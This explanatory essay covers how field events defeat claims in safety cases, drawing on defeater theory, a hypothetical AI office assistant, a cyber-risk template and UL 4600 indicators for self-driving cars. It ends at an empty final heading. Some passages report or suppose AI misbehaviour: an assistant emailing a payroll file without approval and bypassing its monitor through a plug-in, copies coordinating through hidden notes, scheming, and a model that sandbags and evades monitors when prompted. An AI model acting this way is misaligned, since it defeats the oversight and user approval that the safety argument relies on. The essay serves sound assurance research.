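# Which Field Events Should Reopen a Safety Argument, and Which Claims They Defeat

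## How an event can count against a safety argument

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

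A developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, most often the decision to release. Once people start to use the system, things happen that nobody tested for. A field event is anything observed in real use that may bear on the safety argument, including a test that reaches real systems by mistake. Some field events show that part of the argument was wrong, but most do not, and someone has to tell them apart. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the moment of release, whereas safety engineers expect to maintain a case until the system goes out of service. If they are right, developers need a way to update the case in response to later events.

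### A small safety case

Take an invented example. A firm wants to give its office staff an AI assistant that answers email and moves files. Its safety case has three levels:

- Top claim: the assistant is safe enough for the firm's staff to use on their email and files.
  - Sub-claim 1: the assistant does not try to send confidential files outside the firm without the user's approval.
    - Evidence: it made no such attempt in 5,000 simulated tasks.
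  - Sub-claim 2: if the assistant tries a forbidden action, a monitor (a second program that reads each action first) blocks it.
    - Evidence: the monitor blocked all 300 forbidden actions that testers staged.
    - Assumption: every action of the assistant passes through the monitor.

A claim is a statement in the case that can be true or false. Evidence is a record of something measured or observed. The argument is the reasoning that leads from one level to the next, such as from 5,000 clean tests to sub-claim 1, or from the two sub-claims to the top claim. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but doesn't support.

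Real cases are larger, and their top claims can be very hard to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for an AI system open to anyone with a free account. It treats the risk as unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million per year. No field event could test whether the risk is below that threshold in time to be useful. Even if the true risk were a thousand times higher, at one in ten thousand per year, there would be a 99.99% chance of no such event in the first year. Field events therefore nearly always count against the sub-claims, evidence and assumptions that support the top claim. For example, a field event could test the sketch's assumption that the system will improve only by a stated amount after release. The sketch requires a new safety case once the system has improved by that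 amount.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Reasoning of this sort is defeasible, which means that good premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, wrote the pattern as

if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. They took the word from the philosopher John Pollock, who used it for any information that can oblige a reasoner to withdraw the conclusion of such an argument. The dots at the end of the formula matter. Nobody can finish the list, because people put systems into settings, and to uses, that the developer never imagined.

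Pollock separated rebutting defeaters, which show a conclusion to be false, from undercutting defeaters, which remove the evidence's support for the conclusion without showing it to be false. Goodenough and colleagues explain the difference with a stock example from the philosophy of argument: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, and the renunciation is a rebutting defeater. If instead both his parents were foreigners with no legal settlement in Bermuda, that fact is an undercutting defeater, because birth there would not be enough to make him British, though he might have acquired citizenship some other way.

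In *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken adds attacks on the premises, which he calls undermining. If Harry was born in London, the argument that he is British because he was born in Bermuda has a false premise, though he may well still be British.

All of these can happen to the office assistant. In its second month, the assistant tries to email a payroll file to an outside supplier without approval, and the monitor blocks the message. The attempt rebuts sub-claim 1, that the assistant does not attempt this, though it would not have rebutted a sub-claim that allowed a small rate of attempts. It is also a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

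An undercutting event is much less dramatic. Usage logs show that staff mostly give the assistant long email threads with dozens of attachments, while each of the 5,000 tests used a single short message. The test results are accurate and sub-claim 1 may be true, but the tests no longer give much reason to believe it.

As an example of an undermining event, suppose an employee installs a calendar plug-in and an engineer later discovers that the assistant can use it to contact outside services directly. The plug-in gives the assistant a route around the monitor, so the assumption under sub-claim 2 is false, even if the assistant has never taken that route. Evidence can fail in the same way. Goodenough and colleagues list typical undermining defeaters for test results, including a wrong method for judging success and results from a different version of the system.

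An event can count against a safety argument even if it doesn't involve the system the argument covers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined an argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step held that severe harm would require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Against this step, the reviewers cited two earlier accidents. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Both accidents happened without stealth, through access to a privileged system and the failure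 of ordinary controls. They are good evidence against the general premise that severe harm requires expert stealth, but because neither involved a scheming AI, they don't show how likely Gemini was to cause harm by scheming.

### Noticing, looking and deciding

Three steps separate an event from a defeated claim, and people often treat them as one. First, someone notices the event. Second, the event meets a reassessment trigger, a stated condition that requires someone to re-examine the argument. Third, someone evaluates whether the event defeats a claim.

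If nobody had read the monitor's log, the payroll attempt would have gone unnoticed, and sub-claim 1 would have stayed on file as true. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related point about testers who try to break a safety measure and fail. Their failure counts as evidence only if there are reasons to trust their search. Similarly, a year of use with no reported incidents counts as evidence only if there are reasons to think someone would have noticed an incident.

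Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, separates investigating a claim from deciding that it is false. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A reviewer can attach a doubt as bare as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of the case. The affected claim and every claim above it, up to the top claim, then become unsupported, but not false. If an investigation refutes the doubt, the claim recovers its old value. If the investigation sustains the doubt, the developer must revise the case, and perhaps the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept openly as a residual risk.

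The payroll attempt makes sub-claim 1 false, but under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues the top claim only becomes unsupported. The argument was that the assistant is safe enough if both sub-claims hold. To conclude that it is unsafe because one of them fails would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The assistant may still be safe enough because the monitor works, but someone now has to make that argument, since the old one relied on both sub-claims. Bloomfield and colleagues note that if the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", an outsider should treat unsupported much like false. A regulator who demands proof of safety before granting a licence is in that position.

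Goodenough and colleagues reach a similar result by counting doubts. If a claim has survived all five doubts raised against it, they write the confidence in it as 5/5. A sixth, unexamined doubt lowers this to 5/6, even though nobody has yet shown that anything is wrong. The fraction is a tally, not an 83% probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the count does not define how much each doubt matters. A trivial doubt therefore changes the fraction as much as a fatal one.

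For the evaluation itself, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Bloomfield and colleagues use a measure that compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how probable it would be if C were false. They use it mainly to ask whether test results support a claim, but it suits field events equally well. Suppose an employee reports a missing file. Staff mislay files constantly, so such a report might have a 50% chance of arriving in a given week if the sub-claims hold and a 60% chance if they do not. The measure, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, is then about −0.08, or close to zero. Now suppose a supplier reports receiving a payroll file that nobody at the firm approved. If the chance of that report is 0.1% when the sub-claims hold and 20% when they do not, the measure is −2.3.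 In this scheme, strongly negative evidence makes a claim false, provided that somebody has confirmed the report. The numbers here are invented, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not insist on numbers, but it is important to ask how likely the event would have been even if the claim were true.

This approach is hard to apply to a system already in use. Bloomfield and colleagues treat active defeaters as temporary problems that people encounter while writing or assessing a case and then resolve. If their rule were applied literally after release, the top claim would become unsupported every time anyone voiced a doubt, and a firm that ran only fully supported systems would switch its assistant off several times a week. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls for a more workable process that brings new threats to investigators quickly after deployment, with the most significant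 ones first. The developer still has to decide which doubts require investigation and, separately, what the system may do in the meantime.

### Two ways to be wrong

A trigger can reopen a safety argument in response to noise, or fail to reopen it after an event has defeated one of its claims. Both errors happen, and a rule that makes one rarer usually makes the other more common.

Reopening a safety argument because of noise takes work. The outside review of the Gemini case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months for one published argument. A narrow re-check would take less time, but a developer with many products and thousands of reports cannot do even that for every report. Needless reviews also delay useful systems or lead developers to withdraw them, and people who see every report turn into an inquiry may well stop reporting.

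If an event defeats a safety argument and nobody reopens it, the system keeps running under a justification that no longer holds, though the document looks as convincing as it did at release. Users remain exposed to the risk, and the mistake carries over into later decisions because the next version's safety case will probably reuse claims from the last one.

A trigger needs a lower standard of proof than a finding of defeat. Let *p* be the probability that an event reflects a real defeat, *L* the loss if nobody acts on it, and *k* the cost of a response. The response is worth making when *pL* is greater than *k*, that is, when *p* exceeds *k/L*. If the possible loss is $10 million and a review costs $50,000, the firm should review any event with more than a 0.5% chance of reflecting a real defeat. Withdrawing the assistant might cost $2 million, which raises the threshold to 20%. (This assumes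 that the review would find the fault and that withdrawal would prevent the loss.) So it is consistent to open an inquiry into an event while believing that it is very probably nothing. For the most capable AI systems, *L* is both enormous and unknown, which is a reason to set a low trigger but not enough to determine how low.

Both mistakes can also arise from misjudging a failure's scope. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn that reviewers who do not identify the affected component may either ignore a failure or over-generalise it. They propose a standard form that records the affected claim, the event that exposed the problem, its severity, the conditions in which it applies and its current status. Their worked example is the claim that the detect-and-avoid system on a small drone, flying beyond its pilot's sight, reliably identifies nearby airborne hazards. The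 supporting argument rests on the assumption that several sensors together are more reliable than one. In 15 of 100 test missions, the sensors disagreed in glare or partial cloud, and the system switched back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". Combining readings from badly calibrated sensors amplified their shared errors, which undercuts that assumption. The form limits the finding to daytime flights in mixed visibility, so it counts against flying the drone in glare but not at night. Gohar and colleagues show that such forms can be filled in, but leave to future work whether reviewers who use them make fewer mistakes.

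### Severity, novelty and relevance

A trigger has to work before anyone knows whether the claim has been defeated, so it must rely on something observable early. The most familiar basis is severity. A severity threshold requires someone to investigate when an event did, or could have done, more than a set amount of harm. In the arithmetic above, severity gives some indication of *L*. A novelty threshold applies to an event not anticipated in the safety documents. Relevance is the match between the event and a particular claim or assumption, and engineers of self-driving cars make it measurable by attaching a numerical threshold to a single claim.

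An event can meet some of these grounds and not others. Suppose an employee mistypes an address and approves the message, and the assistant sends a merger plan to a competitor. The loss is severe, but the event contradicts neither sub-claim, because the user approved the message. It may show that the case needed a sub-claim about users' mistakes. The calendar plug-in event caused no harm and involved nothing unusual, but it falsifies an assumption. A severity threshold that counted only actual harm would miss it.

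An event can also count against the argument because it is novel. Suppose the assistant begins to leave notes in a shared folder, and other copies of the assistant follow them. This may be harmless, but a trigger based on relevance alone would miss it because no sub-claim mentions it. The notes cast doubt on the step from the two sub-claims to the top claim, which assumes that only file leaks and the monitor needed to be covered.

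The reviewers of the Gemini case wanted developers to state in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate a safety case, because the Gemini case relied on models lacking certain abilities, and developers work to give their models some of those abilities. Such statements make it much easier to judge whether an event is relevant, and harder to deny its relevance if it is embarrassing. But they cover only what somebody thought to write down. Gohar and colleagues raise the same objection to systems that update a safety case automatically, since those systems depend on triggers specified beforehand and cannot handle a change of context.

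## An offensive-cyber safety argument: which event defeats which claim

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system could not cause a certain harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives such an argument for hacking, as a template that developers could fill in with their own test results. That year, AISI thought that models lacked the capabilities for some severe risks, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough.

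This no longer holds for the strongest models. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its Critical level of cyber capability for the first time. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. In one test, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer after the browser had merely opened a web page.

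A result like that defeats an inability argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says that a model with dangerous capabilities needs explicit mitigations and that the safety case has to rest on them. The template is still useful for seeing which events defeat which claims, because Goemans and colleagues spelled out every step from the overall risk down to a test score.

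### From the risk to the test score

Slightly simplified, one branch of the template runs like this:

- Top claim: deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Conventional attacks: in any realistic setting, and even with no safeguards, the system would not uplift attackers who use known methods.
    - Risk model: the system cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
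      - Proxy tasks: the system cannot reach a set score on two suites of hacking exercises.
        - Test result: in the evaluation, it did not score above the baseline.
  - Novel attacks: the system poses no risk of attacks of a kind not yet known.

Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state. A system provides "uplift" if it lets someone perform like a member of a higher tier. For example, a technical non-expert might be a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare. The next tier up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.

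Suppose a data analyst spends $800 and three weeks with the system and gets into a water company's control network. If an apprentice could have done this and the analyst alone could not, the risk-model claim is false. If a consultant with ten years' experience does the same with the system, the claim stands, because she was already above the apprentice tier. The claim also stands if the analyst breaks into a florist's website, which is not critical infrastructure, but that break-in should still worry the developer. Goemans and colleagues ask for tests of at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot enable these is unlikely to enable harder ones. A florist is an easier target than a water company, so the developer may have started with the wrong risk model.

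The hacking exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must find a short string hidden in a target system. Suppose the AI system does badly on them, but investigators of a real break-in later find that it supplied the decisive steps. The scores are still correct, but the inference from them to real hacking ability has failed. The exercises may not have resembled real hacking closely enough, or the evaluators may not have brought out the system's full ability, which Goemans and colleagues call underelicitation.

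One cause of underelicitation is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sandbag without detection when testers push it to evade the monitors. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, but it makes a low score from such a model weaker evidence of inability than it would have been in 2024.

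The test result describes the past, so nothing that happens after release can make it false. Only a discovery about the test, such as a grading script that marked solved exercises as failures, can show that the result was wrong. A developer can therefore still truthfully report that the model scored below the baseline after the safety argument based on that score has failed.

The risk-model claim and the test result also differ slightly in wording. The claim rules out lifting a non-expert to the apprentice's level, but the result, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* states it, rules out only scores *higher* than the apprentice's. A system that exactly matched the apprentice would therefore pass the test as worded, but if the test is a good proxy, the same score would defeat the risk-model claim.

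### Six forms of claim

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketch the kind of argument that has to replace the template. They assume from the start that the model would be dangerous without safeguards. Their top claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold, and three claims support it:

- The assistant can add to that risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway.
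- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies, this help will not push the risk above the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the system is deployed.

The logical form of each claim determines which events can defeat it. If the model attacks a company by itself, with no malicious user involved, the claim about novices is false, but the "if" claim is unaffected. If an engineer switches off a filter for a weekend, the claim about keeping safeguards in place is false, but the other two are unaffected.

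Cyber safety arguments use at least six such forms. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | Event that defeats it | Similar event that leaves it standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | No user can get a working attack on an unpatched flaw from the released system | One user gets one | A tester gets one from a copy with the safeguards off |
| Inability | The model cannot write such an attack, even without safeguards | A tester gets one from a copy with the safeguards off | The model tries, and its attack code does not work |
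| Rate | At most one session in a million leads to harm | Twenty harms in ten million sessions | Twelve harms in ten million sessions |
| Conditional | When the monitor runs, it detects attempted attacks | The monitor reads an attempted attack and passes it | An attack succeeds while the monitor is down |
| Implementation | The monitor reads every run | The monitor is down for an hour, and nothing bad happens | The monitor reads an attempted attack and passes it |
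| Comparative | The system gives attackers no more help than existing tools | In a trial, novices with the system beat novices with existing tools | A criminal uses the system for a phishing email that an older tool could have written |

A single success defeats either a universal claim or an inability claim, so the dispute is usually about scope. OpenAI obtained some of its published Astra results with a special level of access meant for defensive work, not with the default product. That difference doesn't matter for an inability claim, which covers the model with its safeguards off, but it makes the results nearly irrelevant to a claim about what ordinary users can do. For either kind of claim, failures are much weaker evidence than successes, because a year in which no user obtained an attack doesn't show that no user can.

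The conditional claim that a monitor catches misbehaviour whenever it is running is false only if the monitor runs and misses something. The claim would hold even if nobody ever switched the monitor on, so the safety argument also needs an implementation claim, which states where the monitor runs. OpenAI's implementation claim is that it added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools. One unmonitored session of that kind would defeat the claim, even if the session was harmless, but an unmonitored chat without tools would not. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. This would defeat a claim that the monitors catch everything they read, but OpenAI doesn't make that claim. It describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection against the misbehaviour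 that is detected.

Comparative claims are the hardest for a field event to defeat, because even if a criminal used the system, someone still has to work out what he could have done without it. Clymer and colleagues do this with a model that estimates the risk if the developer releases the assistant and subtracts the risk if the developer doesn't. The comparison can also change even if the system stays the same. If a rival gives away a better hacking tool, the claim of "no more help than existing tools" becomes easier to satisfy, though attackers are no less capable.

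Differences in detection can also distort a comparison between models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on reading that reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour being harder to detect. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, so this possibility casts doubt on one comparison without refuting the general claim.

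### How many harms defeat a rate claim

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into giving disallowed cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of the requests. A screenshot of one successful trick doesn't disprove that figure, because a 91.5% refusal rate already implies about one failure in twelve. To defeat a claim about a rate, the count of failures has to be high enough that chance is a poor explanation.

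Take the claim that harm occurs at most once per million sessions. In ten million sessions, the expected number of harms is then at most ten. If the harms are rare and independent, the number observed follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events when λ are expected is

P(*k*) = λ^*k* · e^(−λ) / *k*!

With λ = 10, twelve or more harms would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so a safety team learns very little from counting twelve. Twenty or more would occur about 0.3% of the time, so a count of twenty means that either a rare coincidence has occurred or a claim in the safety case is false.

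Choosing the number at which to reopen the case means trading off false alarms against missed defeats. The middle column below is for a true rate of exactly one per million, the highest the claim allows. The last column is for a true rate of two per million, which would make the claim false.

| Reopen the case at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 harms | 30% | 98% |
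| 15 harms | 8% | 90% |
| 20 harms | 0.3% | 53% |

A team that waits for twenty will almost never raise a false alarm, but it will miss a doubled rate nearly half the time.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what share of harms the team notices. If it notices only half, it should expect at most five reports under the claim, and the chance of twelve or more falls from 30% to about 0.5%, so twelve reports would be strong evidence against the claim. An early harm is also stronger evidence than a late one. If the claim were true, one harm somewhere in ten million sessions would be unremarkable, but the chance of one in the first thousand would be at most 0.1%. The formula fails if the harms are connected. Twenty harmful sessions by one gang using one trick are closer to a single event than to twenty, although the trick will push the rate up if nobody fixes it.

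The team needs about three million sessions without a single harm before it can reject a harm rate above one per million with 95% confidence.

### How far a defeat travels

When an argument needs all of its sub-claims, defeating one leaves every claim above it unsupported but not necessarily false, as with the office assistant. The template's branch on novel attacks is an example. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues base this branch on the claim that, after release, the developer will watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the system offline if necessary.

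*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives these steps hypothetical deadlines. The developer detects every novel attack within one day, revises the case within five more days, and takes the system offline within one day of finding that the top claim no longer holds. If no time passes between the steps, the system is offline within seven days.

Suppose the developer notices an attack only on the third day. The one-day claim is false, so the argument for the seven-day claim fails. But if the revision takes two days and the shutdown one, the system is offline on the sixth day and the seven-day claim is still true. The seven-day claim can also be false when every sub-claim is true. Suppose each team uses its full allowance and meets its deadline, but the revised case waits two days in an executive's inbox. The system then goes offline on the ninth day, because the argument wrongly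 assumed that no time passes between the steps.

This small fragment has seven parts, counting the assumptions that link evidence to claims, and the argument needs all of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, if the parts are independent. One possible remedy is to support a claim with several different lines of argument.

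A claim may survive the defeat of one line of support if another independent line remains. Suppose a developer argues that its model will not help novices attack power stations because the model lacks the skill and because the safeguards would block the request anyway. Either line would be enough alone, so if a tester shows that the model has the skill, the safeguards still support the claim. But if the developer was 90% confident in each line and the two were independent, the chance that both are wrong has risen from 1% to 10%, and somebody has to decide whether that is good enough for release. If both lines relied on the same hacking exercises, a flaw in the exercises could remove both at once.

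The template offers no fallback if its claim about conventional attacks fails. That claim is supposed to hold "even absent safeguards", so adding good safeguards cannot repair it. The developer then needs a new argument for the top claim, as OpenAI did for Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company first warned in August that the model might prove Critical and said it was slowing the release. In September, OpenAI argued that strengthened safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm.

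The new argument must also cover development, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model at that stage, whatever the plans for its release. An attack that the model launched from inside a training run would therefore count directly against the new argument. The same attack might not defeat the template's top claim, which covers only deployment.

An event that defeats one organisation's safety claim can also weaken another organisation's safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, considered a fictional robot maker that wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. The robot maker could base part of its safety case on claims made by the agent's developer, and its case would lose support if an event defeated one of those claims. Barrett and colleagues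 note that AI developers do not currently supply component safety cases for customers to use in this way. A customer who hears of an incident therefore has no written claim to check it against.

### Making a claim too weak to fail

If the wording of a claim determines which events can defeat it, an author can weaken the claim until no event would. For example, the author can change "No user can get a working attack" to "users generally cannot", and then to "the safeguards make it harder". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a legitimate version of this choice, in which a developer can make a very strong claim with lower confidence or a weaker one, such as a cap on the probability of a certain loss, with higher confidence.

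The usual reply is that a weakened sub-claim is harder to defeat but no longer supports the top claim or the decision to release. Suppose the author changes "at most one harm per million sessions" to "at most one per thousand". In ten million sessions the new claim allows 10,000 harms, so 9,000 would not defeat it. But if each harm costs $50,000, it also allows losses of $500 million, and a board is unlikely to accept that as a reason to release an office tool.

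This reply holds only if someone has fixed what the top claim requires. Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought it would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet deliver, and they admit that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An author who weakens a sub-claim can therefore also stretch "unacceptable" so that the weaker sub-claim still seems to support the top claim. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" has the same weakness.

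Clymer and colleagues do better on this point. They ask for a numerical threshold, and one of their sub-claims is that the developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards it. They call the month arbitrary, but if six weeks pass without a correction, that sub-claim is false however anyone interprets "acceptable".

Some claims that no event could defeat are harmless, but their wording still needs checking. Goemans and colleagues treat conventional and novel attacks as opposites, so they take it as logically true that the two together cover all attacks. But their glossary defines conventional attacks as well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using currently unknown methods. A well-understood method that nobody has yet used fits neither definition.

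Weakening a claim is most suspicious after an event has contradicted it. Suppose a security professional uses a released model to produce a working attack, and the developer changes "no user can" to "no user without professional training can". The new claim may be true, and the edit may be an honest correction, but the developer released the model because of the old claim. Whoever approved the release therefore has to decide again using the weaker one.

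## Self-driving cars: measurements attached to claims

UL 4600 is a safety standard for cars and other products that operate without human supervision. The first edition appeared in 2020, and the third added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). A company that follows the standard writes a safety case and attaches safety performance indicators (SPIs) to particular claims. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company knows which claim is in doubt without having to infer it from an accident report.

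A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require manufacturers of self-driving trucks to produce a safety case, and UL Standards & Engagement presents UL 4600 as a way to write one.

### When a measurement is an SPI

Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write UL 4600, noticed that people tended to use the name "safety performance indicator" (SPI) for measurements that had little to do with safety. Koopman and Aaron Kane therefore proposed a narrower meaning in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Under their definition, an SPI is a measured value compared with a threshold, and the result of the comparison has to bear on a claim in the safety case.

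Suppose a company reports that one of its cameras misses 1% of pedestrians. That figure becomes an SPI once the safety case claims that the camera misses at most, say, 2%, and the company checks its measurements against that limit. Without such a claim, nobody can tell from the figure whether 1% is good enough, because that depends on what the other sensors catch and where the car drives.

Koopman and Kane call the remaining measurements key performance indicators (KPIs). Smoothness around corners is a KPI because passengers like a smooth ride. Jerky cornering might also be correlated with crashes, but if the company believes it is, the safety case should contain a claim about cornering. Without such a claim, a month of jerky cornering is not a reason to reopen the case.

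Engineers divide SPIs into lagging indicators, such as collisions, and leading indicators, which are meant to give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (Koopman, 2020) gives an example of a fault that only a leading indicator would reveal in time. A car has two computers so that one can keep driving if the other fails. The safety case assumes that each fails once a year, but one is failing every ten minutes. Passengers may notice nothing all day, yet that computer is failing about 50,000 times as often as assumed. If the two fail independently, both will be down together roughly 50,000 times as often too.

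### From a claim to a review

Koopman's *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (2021) includes a small argument that a car avoids pedestrians, with three sub-claims: the car detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't manoeuvre. Suppose a company builds its safety case around this argument, and its 1,000 robotaxis together drive 100 million kilometres a year. The numbers below are invented, except for the budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres, which Koopman and Kane also use.

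The company also needs an assumption about unusual road users. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Suppose the company's detector has trouble with such children, and the company accepts this in its safety case because they are rare.

| Statement in the safety case | Measurement | Breach |
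|---|---|---|
| Claim: the cars injure at most one pedestrian per 100 million km | Injuries across the fleet in a year | Four or more |
| Claim: the camera misses at most 2% of nearby pedestrians | Share missed by the camera, among pedestrians that the radar and the laser sensor both detect | Above 2% in any week |
| Assumption: a car meets a child like Koopman's at most once per million km | Sightings across the fleet in a week | Eight or more |

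The first row measures an outcome. One injury in the first year is not a breach, because it may be the one that the budget allows. Koopman and Kane point out that an SPI like this is visible only across the fleet and that no single car could act on it. With a threshold of four injuries, the company has a 2% chance of a false alarm in a year when the true rate is exactly at the limit. But if the true rate is twice the limit, the chance of a breach is only 14%. A company that relied on this indicator alone could run an unsafe fleet for years.

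The second row covers how to count the pedestrians a car fails to detect. Koopman proposes comparing the car's sensors. If two out of three detect a person, the car still behaves safely, and the company records a miss for the third. The method can't count a pedestrian whom all three sensors missed.

The third row is an SPI on an assumption. At the assumed rate of one sighting per million kilometres, the fleet should record about two such children a week, and chance would produce eight or more in about one week in a thousand. Suppose the company expands from a desert city to a rainy one, and the next week's recordings contain 30. The assumption is then almost certainly false, even though no car has hurt anyone.

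Suppose the safety case estimated that a car would injure such a child once in every 1,000 meetings. At 100 meetings a year, that is one injury every ten years, a tenth of the budget for pedestrians. Thirty meetings a week, or about 1,560 a year, would cause about 1.6 injuries a year, which exceeds the whole budget. These injuries alone would have only a 7% chance of breaching the outcome indicator in the first year, whereas the assumption indicator gave a warning within a week.

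*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument that UL 4600 relies on. Under that argument, the company should find the root cause of each breach before choosing a response. In this case, the reviewers would check that the sightings are real and then trace them to the new city's weather.

The company could restrict operations by slowing the cars down or keeping them away from schools when it rains, or ground the fleet if the risk had risen enough. It could change the system by training the detector on more pictures of children in rainwear. It also has to correct the safety case. If the new assumption is 1,560 meetings a year and the company wants to keep the old risk of one injury in ten years, it must show that a car injures such a child at most once in about 16,000 meetings, instead of once in 1,000.

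The company might raise the limit to 40 sightings a week and change nothing else. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 lets the creator of a safety case define what "safe" means, which leaves some room for such a change. In this example, though, anyone who repeated the arithmetic linking the assumption to the injury budget would find that the budget no longer held.

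### What a breach proves

Under Koopman and Kane's definition, a breached SPI means that its claim has been falsified. The rule helps get people to act, but it is stronger than the statistics allow. A fleet that meets its budget can still have four injuries in a year, and a faulty sensor log can also cause a breach. The rule makes more sense as a decision to treat the claim as false until a review shows otherwise.

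Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its SPI is still within the threshold. The calendar plug-in, for example, gave the office assistant a route around its monitor. Suppose the firm had an SPI that counted actions missing from the monitor's log, with a threshold of zero. If the assistant never used the new route, the count would stay at zero and the firm would not learn that the route existed. An SPI that counted unreviewed plug-ins with network access would have revealed the problem on the first day, but the firm would have had to anticipate the risk from plug-ins.

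Some engineers want a more gradual effect than "refuted" or "unchanged". Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested one on a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. They divide the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

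belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Before release, the system had detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then added some uncertainty by hand, because they didn't fully trust the data set.

During operation, their SPI computes the share of nearby cones that the detector missed in each video frame. A frame counts as a violation if this share is too high. Frames without violations slowly raise confidence in the claim, while a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief.

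This is deliberately harsher than ordinary counting. If the detector missed ten more cones in a row and the engineers added them to the totals, belief would fall only from 95.6% to 95.2%, because the 2,440 old observations would outweigh the ten new ones. Ten straight misses deserve more attention than that, since they may mean that conditions have changed and the old observations no longer apply. But the harsher method's result is no longer a probability in the usual sense, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody should use it to calculate expected losses.

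All of these experiments took place in a driving simulator, which stores the position of every cone. A real car doesn't have this information and would have to rely on something like Koopman's comparison of sensors.

### Carrying the method over to frontier AI

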